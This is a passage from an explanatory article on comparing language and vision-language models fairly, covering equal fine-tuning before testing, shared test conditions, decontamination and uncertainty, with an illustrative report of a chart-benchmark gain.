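Zhang and colleagues extended the method to 61 language models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model on each benchmark's training set, 1,464 combinations in all, and used Kendall's tau to measure how well the benchmarks' rankings of the models agreed. Tau is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average tau between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 before fine-tuning to 0.76 after, which means the share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked the same way rose from about 76% to 88%.

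That result may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, for instance failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. They also tested no model above 14 billion parameters. Still, agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, so the effect does not depend on a few cases. LM-Harmony's *train-before-test* page now has a leaderboard built on the same method.

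### Equal training for vision-language models

No comparable study of released VLMs seems to exist, but several multimodal projects use part of the method. *VLUE* came close in 2022. It fine-tuned each released model on the same tasks and then tested it on data from other sources. It used the training settings from each model's own paper, so the preparation was similar but not identical.

*Graph-to-Vision* (2025) fine-tuned six lightweight VLMs on the same set of questions about graphs and scored them before and after. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) also fine-tuned its models on the same data to compare its own pretraining methods. Each model trained on Cambrian-7M, a collection of visual instructions, before being tested on 16 benchmarks. Models pretrained only on text first needed an extra stage to connect the image encoder, which shows how hard it is to define equal training for models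 with different architectures.

Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* that general-purpose VLMs matched specialist medical ones on familiar tasks after light fine-tuning, and did better on unfamiliar types of images. The specialists' apparent advantage therefore came partly from training the generalists had lacked. For training to be strictly equal, the specialists would need the same fine-tuning.

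*MINT* (2025) includes a comparison without this adjustment. It reports that a VLM fine-tuned on groups of related tasks beat Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which had no such fine-tuning. That comparison mixes the benefit of grouping the tasks with the benefit of fine-tuning itself. The paper's comparison with the same base model fine-tuned on all 18 datasets at once isolates the effect of grouping much better.

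### Disclosure or equal training

Disclosure takes little work and leaves the released model unchanged, but it depends on honest and complete records. Outsiders cannot check those records when some of the training data is private, as with Qwen-VL. An asterisk next to a score also doesn't show whether the training split added half a point or ten.

Equal training works even if nobody knows what the models trained on before. The main obstacle is access, because it requires model weights or a fine-tuning service, and some companies do not make fine-tuning easy. It also needs suitable training data, which many recent benchmarks lack, and far more computing time than an ordinary test.

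The right method also depends on how the model will be used. A hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on its own scans should look at the scores after equal training, because they estimate how well each model could perform with further training. Someone who will use a model through an app needs the score of the released version.

Giving models the same training before comparing them does not guarantee that a visual benchmark measures vision. Brown and colleagues found with VSI-Bench that training on a benchmark's templates can raise the blind score (the score without video) almost as much as the score with video. Two vision-language models that both received this training might score similarly because both had learned the same answer frequencies. Researchers should therefore measure blind scores before and after the shared training, and test the trained models on data from a second source.

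For closed models, detailed disclosure is usually the only option. Papers on open models can reasonably publish the ordinary score with the model's training history. If they claim that one model is a better starting point than another, they can add the scores after both models receive the same training.

### The same conditions at test time

Two equally prepared models can still receive different tests. The main conditions are:

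- The prompt, including any instruction about answer format. InstructBLIP's TextVQA prompt, for example, also contained text that a separate program had read from the image.
- The image resolution. LLaVA-1.5's comparison includes models that received images 224, 336 and 448 pixels wide. The 448-pixel version of LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 3.9 points higher on VizWiz than the 336-pixel version, but 0.6 lower on ScienceQA.
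- The number of video frames. InstructBLIP received four frames per video. Seed1.5-VL has a budget of 81,920 visual tokens (the units into which it divides images), enough for 640 frames at its lowest resolution.
- The reasoning budget, which is how much text a model may generate before it answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 12-point gain on MMMU-Pro from step-by-step reasoning is larger than most gaps between leading models.
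- The method of extracting an answer. For some datasets, Dai and colleagues did not let InstructBLIP answer freely but chose the option to which it gave the highest probability.

The way researchers extract answers from a model's output can be enough to reverse a study's conclusion. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, trace conflicting findings about VLMs to how each study ran its test. One problem is how to score an answer that is not on the list of categories. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 images, gives 100 answers outside the list and gets 720 of the others right. Its accuracy is 80% if the researchers discard the 100 answers and 72% if they count them as wrong.

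A shared evaluation harness removes many of these differences. This program stores the data split, prompt, generation settings, extraction rule and metric for each benchmark, so researchers can change the model and keep everything else fixed. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran all their models in one such program for text, the LM Evaluation Harness. LMMs-Eval and VLMEvalKit serve the same purpose for VLMs.

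Models evaluated with the same code are not always tested under the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues had to exclude some Gemma models from one analysis because the text harness measured them unreliably. In a multimodal harness, two models may receive the same image file, but each model's software may then shrink it to a different size. A shared prompt can also suit one model better than another, as the option-label experiments showed. The fairest solution is to report two scores for each model, one under shared settings and one under the settings its developers recommend, along with the harness version and any changes to its defaults.

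### Removing test duplicates

Decontamination means finding test items in the training data and removing them before training. For text, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a search that compared the full problem statements of 1,535 training tasks with those of 3,251 test items. The search checked first for identical stretches of text, then for near-duplicates, and finally for tasks with the same meaning.

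A VLM needs an image search too, and the two results have to be combined:

1. Compare every training image with every test image, using a network designed to recognise copies even after cropping or resizing.
2. Compare the questions and answers by exact wording, near-duplicate wording and meaning.
3. If both the image and the question match, remove the training example.
4. If only the image matches, decide by a stated rule. A caption of a test image may give away the answer, or it may be harmless.
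5. If only the question matches, check how specific it is. "How many chairs are in this room?" could appear with thousands of unrelated pictures.
6. Check a sample of the matches by hand, and report the share of the test set affected as well as the share of the training data.

The hand check matters because similar items are not always duplicates, as Xu and colleagues found with medical scans. It is also best to delete the training example and keep the test item. *Learning More May Not Be Better* (2022) removed overlapping training examples for 12 vision-language tasks and left every test set unchanged, so its scores cover the same questions as other published results. Once a model has been trained, its developers can only report the matches and give a second score that excludes the affected test items.

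### Two kinds of uncertainty

A result can vary because training or generation involves chance, and because the test contains only a sample of possible questions. Repeating a run measures only the first kind of variation. *MODIX* (2026), which presents a method for improving VLMs without further training, reports averages over ten runs, with standard deviations below 0.5%, and a significance test. Most papers report less, but ten runs on the same questions cannot show how the result would change with other questions. The smallest of the paper's five gains for Qwen3-VL-8B is 0.63%, or about six answers on a 1,000-question test.

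Standard errors need extra care when questions share an image. *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports means and standard deviations over three training runs, with the same examples in the same order for each condition. Its ChartQA test has 1,077 questions on 359 charts. If a model got either all three questions about a chart right or all three wrong, the standard error would be 1.7 times the value given by the simple formula, which treats questions as independent.

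### A worked report for one gain

Suppose a developer claims that its new model, B, reads charts better than an older model, A. The invented numbers below show what a full report of the gain could contain.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | B scores 83.0% and A 78.0% on a chart benchmark, a gain of 5.0 points |
| Test set | Public test split, 2,500 questions on 1,250 charts |
| Meaning of zero-shot | No examples in the prompt and no known test items in training. B trained on the benchmark's training split and A did not |
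| Duplicate search | Images and text of all B's instruction data; 12 examples removed before training. Language model's pretraining data not searched |
| Conditions | Same harness version, prompt, image size, reasoning budget and answer extraction |
| Versions tried | Eight checkpoints of B, chosen on the validation split |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval of 3.2 to 6.8 points, comparing the models question by question and grouping questions by chart |
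| Blind scores | B 25.0%, A 22.0%, so the vision-blind gap grew by 2.0 points |
| After equal task training | B 85.5%, A 84.5%, a gain of 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5) |
| Charts from other sources | B 62.5%, A 61.0% on 800 questions, a gain of 1.5 points (interval −1.3 to 4.3) |

B's 5-point lead would probably hold up on more questions from this benchmark. But the shared training raised A's score by 6.5 points and B's by only 2.5, which suggests that most of the lead came from B's earlier training on similar questions. The test on other charts is too small to show whether B has any general advantage. The developer could fairly claim that B is better at this benchmark's kind of chart question, but not yet that it is better at reading charts in general.

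If A were a closed model, the developer could not fill in the row for equal training. The developer should then keep the row and write "not possible" in it, so that readers know the gain may come from B's extra training.
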